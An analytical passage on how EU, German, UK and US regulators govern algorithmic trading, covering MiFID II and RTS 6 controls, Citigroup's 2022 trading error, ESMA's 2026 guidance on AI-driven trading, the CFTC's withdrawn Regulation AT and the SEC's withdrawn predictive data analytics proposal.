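An investment firm in the European Union that trades by algorithm has to stress-test its systems every year, as a US exchange does. This duty depends on how the firm trades, not on its size. EU law defines algorithmic trading and sets out a list of duties for firms that use it, so it departs further from technology neutrality than the US market access rule or Regulation SCI. Germany passed a similar law in 2013, while the EU was still negotiating its own.

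### Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act

In 2011, the German government told the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, that the American flash crash had intensified the country's debate about high-frequency trading. A draft law followed in 2012, and Ortkemper (2012) explained the reasons for it on behalf of BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, in *New rules for high-frequency trading*. Fast programs could overload an exchange with orders. One algorithm's response to a market event could also set off a chain of responses from other algorithms, making prices swing more widely.

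Her other reasons concerned gaps in the existing rules. Germany required a licence from firms that provided financial services, but not from firms that traded only for their own account. That test makes sense for protecting customers, but a high-frequency firm can have no customers and still send a large share of an exchange's orders.

The exchanges' surveillance staff could not tell whether an algorithm had produced a particular order or, if a firm ran several, which one. When an algorithm malfunctioned, they could not quickly shut it out while leaving the rest of the firm's trading alone.

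The Bundestag passed the act on 28 February 2013, according to BaFin's *High-frequency trading* (2013), and most of it took effect on 15 May. BaFin's *Translation of the main provisions of the High Frequency Trading Act* (2014) shows how the act dealt with the gaps. High-frequency traders now needed a licence even if they traded only for themselves or reached the exchange through another firm's connection. Exchange members had to mark orders generated by algorithms and identify the algorithm. The exchanges' supervisory authorities could demand a description of a firm's trading strategies and prohibit a strategy.

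Other provisions did not need a definition of algorithmic trading. Every exchange member had to keep a reasonable ratio between its order messages and its completed trades in each security, measured monthly. A firm that sends 50,000 messages to enter, change or cancel orders for a share and completes 500 trades has a ratio of 100 to 1. The act set no maximum and left the details to the exchanges, which could suspend a member that broke their limits for up to six months. The rules also applied to people trading manually, but they could not enter orders fast enough to break them.

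Even the marking of orders did not strictly require a rule specific to algorithmic trading, because an exchange could get the same information if every order had to identify the person or program behind it. The licensing requirement is a better argument for naming the technology, because the alternative was to license everyone who traded on their own account on an exchange, including firms that posed little risk.

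Naming the technology meant defining it. In questions to the government in 2014 (*Aufsicht über in Deutschland tätige Hochfrequenzhändler*), Green members of the Bundestag complained that high-frequency trading was hard to define because its practices were varied, complex and constantly developing. According to BaFin's *Algorithmic trading and high-frequency trading*, the German act drew largely on the draft EU directive, and its main requirements continued after the directive took effect. Drawing on the draft helped the act last, although legislators had to change its criterion for a high rate of messages to match the EU's.

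### Who counts as an algorithmic trader

The European Union's *Directive 2014/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called MiFID II, has governed investment firms and trading venues since 3 January 2018. Article 4(1)(39) defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and size, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to a market, confirm them, process them without setting any parameter, or handle completed trades.

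The EU's definition of algorithmic trading does not depend on speed or scale, so a bank that uses a program once a month to spread a purchase over an afternoon is engaged in algorithmic trading that afternoon. The CFTC proposed a comparable definition for US futures markets and then withdrew it.

MiFID II treats high-frequency trading as a subset of algorithmic trading. To fall within it, a firm must use infrastructure that minimises delays, such as computers placed beside the exchange's own. Its system must also decide on individual orders without a person and send messages at a high rate. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Algorithmic trading in commodity derivatives* gives the threshold as an average of two messages a second in one security, or four a second across all the securities on a trading venue. Two a second comes to 61,200 messages over a trading day of eight and a half hours, a number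 the malfunctioning algorithm in the SEC's $720 million example would have sent in about a minute.

A high-frequency trading firm must keep a time-ordered record of every order, including those it cancelled. It may also lose an exemption from licensing. For example, a company with duties under the EU's carbon market can normally trade emission allowances for itself without a licence, but not if it uses a high-frequency technique.

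Most disputes concern the wider category. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the national regulators that enforce MiFID II, and its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how it interprets the definition for three kinds of system that are hard to classify: alerts, order routers and programs whose orders a trader approves.

| System | What the program decides | Is it algorithmic trading? |
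|---|---|---|
| An alert tells a trader that a share looks cheap, and the trader writes the order | Nothing about the order | No, if no algorithm then executes the order |
| A router sends a whole order to one exchange | Only the venue | No |
| A router splits the order into pieces and times them | The size and timing of each piece | Yes |
| A program proposes 5,000 shares at €20, and a trader clicks to approve | Price and size | Yes |

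The alert falls outside the rules because a person sets every parameter. The briefing does not clearly settle whether the rules cover an alert that also suggests a price and size, which the trader then retypes into another system. ESMA excludes tools that only inform a trader, but it includes the program that needs a click because that program chooses the price and size, and this alert in effect does the same.

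Under the directive, a router counts as algorithmic trading only if it changes something besides an order's destination. Knight Capital's SMARS would have counted, because it cut parent orders into child orders. A simple router that malfunctioned and sent the same order a thousand times could do similar damage without counting. *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets* (2020), an Oxford thesis, criticises the EU regime for assuming that simpler execution algorithms carry less risk. The accidents involving Knight's router and the selling program in the 2010 flash crash support this criticism, since both programs only executed decisions that people had already made.

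ESMA's answer on human approval is the most open to challenge. A trader who considers each order and can reject it is arguably intervening in more than a "limited" way. ESMA says approval does not change the fact that a computer set the price or size, and it excludes only systems where people determine all the parameters. This reading gives the phrase about human intervention little effect. It is easier to defend as policy, because otherwise a firm could escape the rules by hiring someone to approve several hundred orders an hour.

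### What the firm has to do

Article 17 of the directive requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to have controls that make its systems resilient, keep them within limits and stop them from sending erroneous orders or contributing to a disorderly market. The firm must also notify its own regulator and the regulator of each trading venue where it trades this way. Its own regulator can ask for details of its strategies, limits and tests at any time.

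A technical standard known as RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* of 19 July 2016, sets detailed requirements for a trading algorithm throughout its working life. Before using a new algorithm, a firm must test it on systems separate from its live ones and check that it communicates properly with the exchange. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise its release. The firm must also set initial limits on the number of securities the algorithm trades, orders it sends and venues it uses, and record who makes and who approves every later change.

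Once the algorithm is running, the firm must operate several controls.

- Price collars block or cancel orders outside a set price range.
- Maximum values and volumes stop unusually large orders.
- Message limits cap the number of orders, changes and cancellations.
- A throttle switches the system off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee switches it back on.
- A kill function lets the firm cancel any or all of its open orders immediately.

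Staff must monitor trading in real time, and alerts must reach them within five seconds of the event. Each year the firm's risk managers assess its compliance and write a validation report. Internal auditors, if the firm has them, check the report, and senior management approves it. The annual stress test doubles the highest number of messages and the highest trading volume of the previous six months. That margin is modest compared with the surge that stopped Nasdaq's price feed in August 2013, which reached 26 times the usual traffic.

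The throttle might have stopped Knight's router. The rules on changes would have helped less, because RTS 6 requires a review before a firm alters its live systems, and Knight's technician missed a server during the installation.

MiFID II also bans naked access. A firm that lets customers trade under its code must run its own checks on their orders and keep sole control of the limits, as under the US market access rule. These requirements apply even if the firm does no algorithmic trading itself.

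RTS 6 is not technology-neutral in scope or means, because it applies only to algorithmic trading and prescribes particular controls. MiFID II's general duties to manage risk and keep services running are technology-neutral, and they apply to both manual and algorithmic trading. For orders entered by hand, ESMA reads these duties as requiring some protection against mistaken orders, such as a size limit, but lets firms choose which protection to use.

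Even for algorithms, the standard does not define an "uncommonly large" order. Each firm sets its own numbers, taking account of its capital, strategy and risk tolerance.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

A mistake at Citigroup's London trading company shows how much depends on those numbers. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes it minute by minute. On Monday 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created 349 sell orders in 13 countries, worth $444 billion in total.

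The trader checked the size of the basket in a field that should have revealed the mistake. Its data feed was down, so the system substituted a price of minus 1 and displayed minus 58 million, which looked right to the trader. At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up window listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18, and the trader overrode the optional ones without scrolling down. The trader then clicked "OK" in a last window that showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

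Citigroup had two kinds of limit. A hard block cancelled an order and the trader could not override it, while a soft block only produced a warning. Its hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket, and CitiSmart, the program that executed the orders, had further controls.

| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket that the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
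| Rejected by CitiSmart at the start | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still running until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

CitiSmart was using a program that spread sales over the day in line with trading volume, which greatly reduced the harm. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had intended, in just under 14 minutes. Within five minutes of the first sale, an index of European shares excluding the UK had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million, about 3.4% of the value it sold.

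The existing controls were far too loose. The 349 orders in the intended basket would have averaged about $166,000 each, but the hard block on a single order was $2 billion, about 12,000 times as much. CitiSmart suspended trading in a share once its price moved 15%. The limit had been 5% until March 2020, when staff raised it because of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed it afterwards.

Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although its New York desk had used one since 2013. The FCA found that such a block would have prevented the whole incident. RTS 6 does not mention baskets. The nearest requirement in its article on pre-trade controls is that firms block orders that threaten their own risk thresholds. Citigroup added a $4 billion basket limit within two weeks, but that is about 69 times the $58 million the trader meant to trade, so a similar error that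 turned $58 million into $3 billion would not be blocked.

Alerts did not help either. CitiSmart generated 284 of them in six seconds, as fast as the EU standard could require. But the team that normally monitored them was on leave, and the desk covering for it spent the next minutes telephoning colleagues and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts. The trader had noticed an odd position, found the error and cancelled the orders about 20 minutes before that team sent an e-mail at 9:31.

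The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, fined it £33.9 million. Together the fines exceeded Citigroup's loss from the error, whereas Knight's penalty was smaller than its loss. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) covers four years of weak controls as well as the morning of the error. Citigroup had tested each system separately but never followed a trade through all of them. Supervisors and the firm's own auditors had warned about its trading controls, and in 2018 another badly handled large order had cost it $2.7 million.

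Both regulators relied on general principles, such as the duty to act with skill, care and diligence, as well as on their rules for algorithmic trading. They could probably have punished Citigroup under the general principles alone. The algorithmic trading rules applied only because a program divided up the sales after a person made the mistake. If the trader had sent the same orders to the exchanges by hand, only the general duties would have applied, although an error of that size would have been at least as dangerous. The US rule avoids this inconsistency by covering every order.

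### The review of pre-trade controls

After the crash, ESMA and national regulators sent questionnaires to a sample of EU firms. In January 2024 they launched a fuller review, which ESMA (2024) said would examine how firms set their limits, who monitored them and what happened when a firm outsourced its trading to another country.

ESMA announced the results on 2 July 2025. Most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading and risk management, according to Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025). But Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that ESMA also found practices "often divergent and not always robust", more than seven years after RTS 6 began to apply. This is not surprising, since the standard lists the controls and leaves firms to decide how strict they should be. Some divergence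 is legitimate, because a market maker and a pension fund's broker need different limits, but weak controls are harder to justify.

### ESMA's 2026 briefing and artificial intelligence

ESMA turned the findings into guidance in its briefing of 26 February 2026. Much of it reads like a response to Citigroup and Knight. ESMA does not accept a limit as a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it, and traders must not get around a hard block by splitting an order into smaller pieces. It recommends that firms require traders to take a deliberate step, such as re-entering the order, to dismiss a soft warning. A firm must also compare the total of its child orders with the parent order, to catch a program stuck in a loop.

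The briefing then applies the rules to artificial intelligence, which neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions. It defines an algorithm as a computerised set of instructions or rules that determines at least one parameter of an order. A machine-learning model that chooses when to buy meets this definition just as a formula does. ESMA could therefore extend the rules to AI by explaining how three existing duties apply.

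The annual self-assessment should cover the firm's use of AI, and the firm should consider new tests after retraining a model. Compliance staff must have a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, so ESMA concludes that firms should be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

The last of these stretches the text the furthest. Someone can understand in general how a neural network learns, what data it uses and what limits apply to it without being able to explain why it bought a particular share. RTS 6 requires only the general understanding, so a firm could reasonably argue that ESMA has added to the requirement.

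ESMA's warning about small changes is better founded. If a firm recalibrates a model twenty times and its typical order grows by 3% each time, no single change looks important enough to test, but the typical order ends up about 80% larger (1.03^20 ≈ 1.81). The firm would miss this increase if it compared each version only with the one before.

Testing also becomes less informative when a system can respond differently to the same inputs. If a fault occurs at random once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it about nine times out of ten. RTS 6 requires methods that ensure an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", and that standard is demanding for such a system. The limits on orders therefore matter more, because they work whatever caused the order. ESMA accordingly tells firms setting these limits to consider whether their trading signals come from deterministic technology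 or from techniques such as generative AI.

Law firms that advise traders read the briefing broadly. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* warns that seemingly basic automation of order processing could count as algorithmic trading even if a person authorises each order. Linklaters notes that AI trading is not currently a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, so most of the relevant duties come from the trading rules.

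ESMA's supervisory briefing is not binding (ESMA, 2026), but national regulators can use it in inspections. The Central Bank of Ireland drew attention to it in April with *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). A firm that disagreed with the briefing could argue its own interpretation in court.

The briefing also says that professional trading without algorithms is now an exception. If that is right, the EU's special rule has become close to a general one, because its definition has stayed the same while algorithmic trading has spread to nearly everybody. The definition's breadth has helped the rule last, since a firm cannot easily avoid it by switching to another technique. It also makes the definition less useful for identifying risky firms, so regulators have to rely on the standard's instruction to match controls to the nature, scale and complexity of each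 business.

### The same rules in the United Kingdom

The UK kept these rules as domestic law when it left the EU's single market at the end of 2020. The FCA's glossary entry *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* repeats the directive's definition and cites it. According to the FCA's *Article -1 Interpretation*, the definition of algorithmic trading now comes from UK regulations of 2017. Norton Rose Fulbright says the UK and EU definitions of high-frequency trading are the same. The UK's copy of RTS 6, published as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), includes a note that the FCA and PRA may amend it. As of October 2025, the FCA was still publishing the 1 January 2021 version of its testing requirements.

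The Citigroup fines were imposed under the British version of a European rule, for trades on exchanges outside Britain. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of Tom Ogg, who advised the PRA. The FCA took a practical view of what the definition of algorithmic trading covers. It expected controls on the system where the trader typed the order, because that system could send instructions to an algorithm.

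ESMA's briefing has no formal status in the UK, although Macfarlanes suggests that British firms may find it useful as context. A bank with desks in London and Paris is therefore subject to rules with nearly identical wording that two authorities can interpret separately. If its traders approve every order that a program proposes, ESMA expects the Paris desk to treat this as algorithmic trading, but the FCA would be free to read "limited or no human intervention" more narrowly for the London desk.

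## Regulation Automated Trading: the US futures rule that was withdrawn

In December 2015 the CFTC proposed a special rule for algorithmic trading, known as Regulation AT. The proposal defined the activity and gave duties to the firms that did it, as the EU had, and would have extended regulation to firms that traded only for themselves, as Germany had. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal and adopted three short principles for exchanges. These cover every electronic order, whether a person or a program writes it.

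### The 2013 questions and the 2015 proposal

The CFTC wrote its rules for traders when people shouted orders at each other in a pit. By 2014, according to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), more than 95% of trading on futures exchanges was electronic, and automated systems were on at least one side of almost 80% of the volume in some types of contract. But a firm that traded only with its own money could stay unregistered, however much it traded.

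Some neutral duties still applied to the exchanges where such a firm traded. Since 2012 each futures exchange has had to monitor trading in real time and maintain controls, such as trading pauses, that reduce the risk of disruption. CME had such a control before the rule required it, and its five-second pause helped end the E-Mini's fall in the flash crash. So the CFTC had less evidence that neutral duties had failed than the SEC had in 2010, when some brokers could not see the orders going out under their names.

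In September 2013 the CFTC issued a concept release, which a regulator uses to seek comments before drafting a rule. The release contained more than 120 questions about risk controls for automated trading. Faegre Drinker's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles* traces it to the flash crash and the Knight Capital failure. Of the two, only the flash crash involved a market that the CFTC oversees, because Knight's router traded shares.

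The commissioners voted unanimously to publish the proposal that followed. Under it, a small firm with no customers that used a program to trade futures through a direct connection to the exchange would have had to register as a "floor trader", a category created for people trading in the pits, and join an industry self-regulatory body. It would also have had to test and monitor its program, put automatic checks on its orders, keep its source code and send the exchange an annual report on its controls. Its broker and the exchange would each have had to check the orders too.

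The proposal's definition of algorithmic trading resembled the EU's but also covered programs that only choose where to send an order, which the EU rules exempt. The CFTC argued that a faulty router could disrupt a market as badly as any other program, and said nobody had given it persuasive evidence to the contrary. The definition excluded only orders for which a person had typed in every detail.

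### How many firms would have counted

The CFTC estimated that about 420 firms would have duties as algorithmic traders, including about 100 that it did not yet register. Commenters expected far more. The Managed Funds Association, a trade body for hedge funds, calculated that if even half of the registered fund managers and trading advisers used an execution algorithm, those two groups alone would include at least 1,270 algorithmic traders.

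Much of the uncertainty came from the phrase "direct electronic access", which meant sending orders to an exchange without first routing them through a clearing member. An unregistered firm had to register only if it had this access. CME told the CFTC that the phrase might cover nobody, because clearing members already had to control their customers' automated orders, or might cover thousands of firms if the agency read it broadly.

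In November 2016 the CFTC published a revised version.

| | December 2015 | November 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Size test for firms | None | An average of 20,000 contracts a day over six months |
| Estimated number of firms with duties as algorithmic traders | 420 | 120 |
| Who checks orders before they trade | The trading firm, its broker and the exchange | The trading firm or its broker, and the exchange |
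| Orders that must pass the checks | Algorithmic orders | All electronic orders |
| Yearly paperwork | A report to the exchanges | A shorter certification |
| CFTC access to source code | Staff could ask to inspect it | A subpoena or a "special call", each needing a vote of the commissioners |

Of the 120 firms, 50 would have been new registrants, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Approves Supplemental Proposal for Proposed Regulation AT*.

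The 2016 version also defined direct access so broadly that almost every electronic order qualified. The main exception was an order that a broker entered after a customer gave it by phone or in writing. Whether a firm had to register therefore depended almost entirely on the size test. That test was easy to apply because it added up a firm's contracts across all products and exchanges, including those of its affiliates.

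It also missed firms that trade heavily only occasionally. The company whose algorithm sold 75,000 E-Minis on 6 May 2010 would have averaged about 600 contracts a day from that sale over the roughly 125 trading days in half a year. It would have needed to trade 2.5 million contracts in that period to reach the threshold. The CFTC noticed the problem and asked whether to average only over the days when a firm traded.

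Small firms can have faulty programs too. At a public meeting in June 2016, trading firms including Knight's successor KCG warned that even a small volume of trading could put a market at risk. Knight's disaster had started with 212 small orders. The CFTC responded to the warning by proposing that brokers check the electronic orders of everyone below the threshold. This change, the most important of 2016, made the order controls technology-neutral in scope, like those under the market access rule. Only registration, testing and the source-code provisions remained specific to algorithmic traders.

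### The dispute over source code

The 2015 proposal treated source code like any other business record that a registered firm must keep and show to the CFTC on request. Firms objected strongly. Source code is usually an automated trader's most valuable asset, according to Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016). At the time, the CFTC could obtain it only by subpoena, which the recipient can challenge. Firms also worried that hackers might steal code from the agency.

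The CFTC replied that commenters had misunderstood it and that it had never intended to collect everyone's code in a central store. It said it already handled trade secrets every day and that its rules forbade employees to disclose them. It also pointed out that subpoenas are usually used to investigate suspected lawbreaking. The special call was for cases where staff might need to see how a program worked after a market disruption, even though nobody suspected a crime.

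In the 2016 version, both routes to the code needed a vote of the commissioners, so the remaining disagreement was mostly about the legal protections that come with a subpoena. The commissioners still split 2 to 1 on publishing the revision. FIA (2016), the futures industry's trade association, reported that Christopher Giancarlo opposed it mainly because the CFTC could obtain code without a subpoena. He had joined the unanimous vote a year earlier, when the proposal gave staff easier access.

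Some commenters made a more practical objection, that regulators can learn little from code without the log files that show what a program did. Knight's case supports them, because someone who read only its new code would have found nothing wrong. The 2016 version did cover related records as well as code. A rule limited to logs, test results and installation records might have met most of the CFTC's need and provoked less opposition. EU regulators can ask a firm for details of its strategies, limits and tests, which is closer to such a rule.

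### Cost, overlap and the evidence about risk

Exchanges and trade associations complained most often about cost and duplication, arguing that a second and third check on the same order added expense but little safety. Cutting the levels of control from three to two did not satisfy them. In 27 further letters, commenters argued among other things that the revised rules were too prescriptive, overlapped with each other and would cost more than they were worth.

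The number of objections is a poor guide to whether the rule was too strict. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) says that all 19 letters submitted after the June 2016 meeting expressed concern, but one came from Better Markets, which campaigns for tighter financial regulation. Commissioner Rostin Behnam later noted that Better Markets and another campaign group, Americans for Financial Reform, had considered the 2015 proposal too loose.

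The most serious criticism was that the CFTC had never shown that automated orders were riskier than other electronic ones. Heath Tarbert, who chaired the agency in 2020, said that Regulation AT assumed they were. He pointed out that people entering orders by hand also cause disruptions, as Citigroup's trader later did in London. In a 2019 study, CFTC staff found that automation had grown steadily across futures markets and that its growth had no general correlation with daily volatility. In some markets, volatility fell as automation rose.

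That study is good evidence about ordinary days but weak evidence about accidents, because a price that collapses and recovers within twenty minutes may barely affect a daily measure, and averaging hides rare failures. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, a research and campaign group, asked for research on price swings within the day. The CFTC replied that it or industry bodies might do such studies in future.

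The criticism is also stronger for some parts of Regulation AT than for others. If a typed order and a computer-generated one can do the same damage, there is no good reason to check only the second, and the CFTC had accepted this by 2016. Testing is different because only a program can be tested before it trades, so a regulator that wants firms to find faults in advance has to write a rule about software.

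### The vote to withdraw

The CFTC did not finish the rule under Giancarlo, who led the agency from 2017 to 2019. On 25 June 2020 the commissioners voted 3 to 2, along party lines, to withdraw it. Tarbert, Brian Quintenz and Dawn Stump voted in favour, and Behnam and Dan Berkovitz voted against.

The majority withdrew the proposal instead of letting it lapse, and specifically rejected the registration of firms that neither held customers' money nor acted as intermediaries, access to source code without a subpoena, and detailed lists of required controls. A later Commission could propose these measures again, but it would have to explain why it had changed its mind.

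Tarbert argued that Regulation AT would have frozen a list of controls drawn up in 2015, although futures volumes had since grown by more than 50%. This is less persuasive than it sounds because the types of control have changed slowly, even though the numbers in them need frequent revision. The CFTC's guidance to exchanges already recommended limits on order size, price collars and message throttles, and the EU's 2016 list contains much the same controls.

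Quintenz said that exchanges and trading firms already had their own good reasons to prevent accidents, and called the source-code provisions "likely unconstitutional". Behnam replied that the industry's dislike of a few ideas did not justify discarding the rest. He also described a separate vote to withdraw a unanimously approved proposal as "highly unusual". Berkovitz conceded that some elements might have gone too far, but thought the comments on them were still worth studying.

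### The three principles that replaced it

According to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020), the CFTC voted 4 to 1 on the same day to propose a replacement based on long discussions with FIA's members and other market participants. It adopted the final version that December, again by 4 to 1, and exchanges had to comply by July 2021. Under the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), an exchange must do three things.

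1. It must adopt rules for its traders that prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions associated with electronic trading.
2. It must put all electronic orders through its own pre-trade controls.
3. It must promptly notify CFTC staff of any significant disruption and explain the cause and the remedy.

An exchange satisfies the first two principles if its rules and controls are "reasonably designed". The CFTC judges this objectively and may question an exchange whose controls differ sharply from those of similar exchanges.

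The principles are not completely neutral, because they name electronic trading and require checks before a trade. But electronic systems handled about 96% of futures trading by then, and the principles treat typed and automated orders alike. The exchange operator ICE supported covering all electronic orders because anyone who trades electronically can disrupt a market. The broad coverage also spared the CFTC another argument about who counts as an algorithmic trader.

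The main burden moved from about 120 trading firms and their brokers to 17 exchanges. This suits futures better than shares, because the exchange that lists a futures contract sees every order for it, while a fault at a share-trading firm can send orders to a dozen markets at once. But an exchange sees an order only when it arrives, and it learns how a firm tests its software only if the exchange's rules require the firm to show it. ICE makes firms pass a test before they connect, but the principles leave that choice to each exchange.

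The CFTC also limited the principles to unintentional malfunctions, and said that prices out of line with economic conditions are not enough by themselves for the principles to apply. The selling program in the flash crash did what its owner had told it to do, so its sale might well fall outside them. In that case, exchanges would have to rely on the older duty to maintain trading pauses and similar controls.

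CME, ICE and Better Markets disagreed about much else, but all told the CFTC that the new principles largely repeated this older duty. The agency answered that the older rules dealt mainly with sudden price moves, while the new ones also covered problems such as a flood of messages that keeps other traders out. Behnam was unconvinced, observing that three sentences had replaced more than six pages of rules and that the CFTC believed exchanges were already doing most or all of what it now required. *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* explains that he voted for the final version partly because it preserved the CFTC's power to interpret and enforce the standards.

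Better Markets and Americans for Financial Reform also objected that exchanges earn their money from the large traders they would have to restrain. The CFTC replied that it examines exchanges for conflicts of interest. It also did not expect traders to move to a laxer exchange, because trading in a given contract tends to concentrate in one place. But an exchange with no close rival also loses little business if it is careless.

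### Whether futures markets have fared worse

Behnam cited two episodes as evidence that futures markets needed more than the principles, and both happened before the CFTC adopted the principles. In September and October 2019, the volume of data from trading in Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on interest rates, reportedly rose tenfold. Behnam argued that a CFTC rule requiring message limits could have prevented the surge. The exchange solved the problem itself, but only after the surge had happened, by increasing its penalties for excessive messages and cutting off repeat offenders.

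The other episode came on 20 April 2020, when the price of the expiring US crude oil contract fell by more than $39 a barrel in 20 minutes and settled at minus $37.63. The fall triggered the exchange's automatic pauses, but the price kept dropping. The pandemic had cut demand when oil was already plentiful, and anyone who still held the contract the next day might have had to take delivery. Controls that compare each order with recent prices can slow a fall made up of many small steps, but they can't bring in buyers, so Regulation AT would probably not have changed the outcome. Behnam's complaint about timing is harder to answer, because the CFTC withdrew the proposal two months later, before its staff had studied how the controls had performed that day.

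No crash like that of 2010 seems to have started in a US futures market since the principles took effect. The most serious interruption was probably in November 2025, when a cooling failure at a data centre, unrelated to traders' algorithms, stopped trading on CME's electronic platform for more than ten hours. Smaller disruptions are hard to count because exchanges report them to CFTC staff by e-mail and the agency does not appear to publish the reports. The agency had expected no more than 25 a year.

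Comparing the years before and after 2020 cannot show whether withdrawing Regulation AT did harm, because the rule was never in force. Europe is a slightly better comparison, since its special rules for automated trading did not prevent Citigroup's error in 2022. But that was a single accident in a different kind of market, and it was caused mainly by loose limits.

The withdrawal may matter most after a serious failure at an unregistered firm. No CFTC rule specifically requires such a firm to keep old versions of its trading programs, so the version investigators need might no longer exist.

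## The SEC's withdrawn proposal on predictive data analytics

The CFTC replaced Regulation AT with a narrower rule, but the SEC withdrew its proposal on predictive data analytics less than two years after issuing it and did not replace it. The proposal covered software that influences customers before they place an order, an earlier stage of trading than in the other cases.

Predictive data analytics means using software to find patterns in large amounts of data and predict events or people's behavior. A brokerage app might use it to predict which customers will respond to a message about a risky product that earns the firm a high commission. On 26 July, the SEC (2023) proposed requiring broker-dealers and investment advisers (firms paid to advise on or manage investments) to address such conflicts of interest. NAPA, a trade association for retirement-plan advisers, reported that the commissioners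 split 3 to 2 along party lines.

### What firms would have had to do

The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) would have applied to firms that used a "covered technology" in an "investor interaction". It defined a covered technology as a function, algorithm, model or similar process that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". An investor interaction meant almost any communication with an investor, as well as trading in an account that the firm managed. Order routing, password resets and other clerical work fell outside the rule. A broker's investors were only its retail customers, while an adviser's included all its clients and the investors in funds it advised.

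The proposal would have required a firm to look for conflicts in each covered technology and test it before first use, after any material change, and periodically after that. A conflict would have existed if the technology took any interest of the firm into account, however small its weight. If the conflict put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate it or neutralise its effect, and disclosing it would not have been enough.

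A hypothetical app that ranks three funds shows the difference between eliminating and neutralising a conflict of interest. All three track the same index, so the cheapest is best for the customer.

| Fund | Customer's yearly cost on $10,000 | Fund's yearly payment to the firm | Score: payment minus cost | Score with cost counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $0 | −10 | −20 |
| B | $40 | $35 | −5 | −45 |
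| C | $15 | $12 | −3 | −18 |

If the app ranks funds by payment minus cost, fund C comes first and fund A last. The firm could eliminate the conflict by removing the payments from the score, which would put fund A first. It could instead try to neutralise the conflict with what the SEC called a "counterweight", such as counting the cost twice. This moves fund B to the bottom, but C still ranks above A, so the firm would need a heavier counterweight. The SEC suggested finding such problems by running the program with and without the firm's interest and comparing the results.

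### A spreadsheet, a notification and an AI recommendation

| Example | Covered? | Consequence for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser's spreadsheet uses past returns to recommend a mix of shares and bonds | Yes | It must check the spreadsheet for conflicts and keep records, even if it finds none |
| An app sends notifications about a product to customers who linger over it | Yes | It must change the program if it serves the firm at the customers' expense |
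| A broker asks an AI model for a trading recommendation and e-mails it to a customer | Yes | It must be able to identify any conflict in the model, add controls or stop using it |

The SEC itself gave the spreadsheet as an example. It said that a firm with simple tools could take simpler steps, such as checking whether the calculation favours options that earn the firm more. Read literally, the definition could also cover a formula that an adviser works out by hand.

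The notification is closest to what worried the SEC. Even if the program never uses the firm's revenue directly, it may be designed to increase trading, which the SEC would have treated as indirectly taking revenue into account. A screen that only showed a customer's balance would have been exempt.

The proposal would have covered the AI recommendation even though a person sends it, much as ESMA treats a program as algorithmic trading even when a trader approves its orders. The SEC acknowledged that a firm might not know what data a large language model was trained on, for instance if the developer had used the entire internet, but this would not have excused the firm. The SEC suggested adding features that explain the model's answers, but a language model can give a plausible reason that does not describe how it reached its answer. A firm could also have neutralised a conflict by having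 trained staff forward only the answers they judged free of it, although it would have lost much of the speed that made the technology attractive.

### Why the SEC wanted more than the existing duties

Advisers and brokers already had duties about conflicts of interest. An investment adviser is a fiduciary, so it must put its client's interests before its own and either eliminate its conflicts or disclose them fully. Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends an investment. Both duties apply whether a person or a program produces the advice.

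Regulation Best Interest applies only to recommendations. In 2021 Robinhood, whose customers choose their own trades on a phone app, told the SEC that the agency had said the regulation did not cover Robinhood's business model. A firm may influence customers without legally recommending anything, for example when its app celebrates a trade or sends a list of the day's biggest price movers. The proposal would have covered these practices.

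The SEC's other argument was about scale. Someone who phones 50 customers a day would need about 80 working years to reach a million, but a program can message them all within minutes. If the program favours the firm, the same bias could affect the firm's chatbot, notifications and automated advice at once. Disclosure seemed inadequate because the program might adapt to each customer's habits, so an accurate warning would be long, technical and soon out of date.

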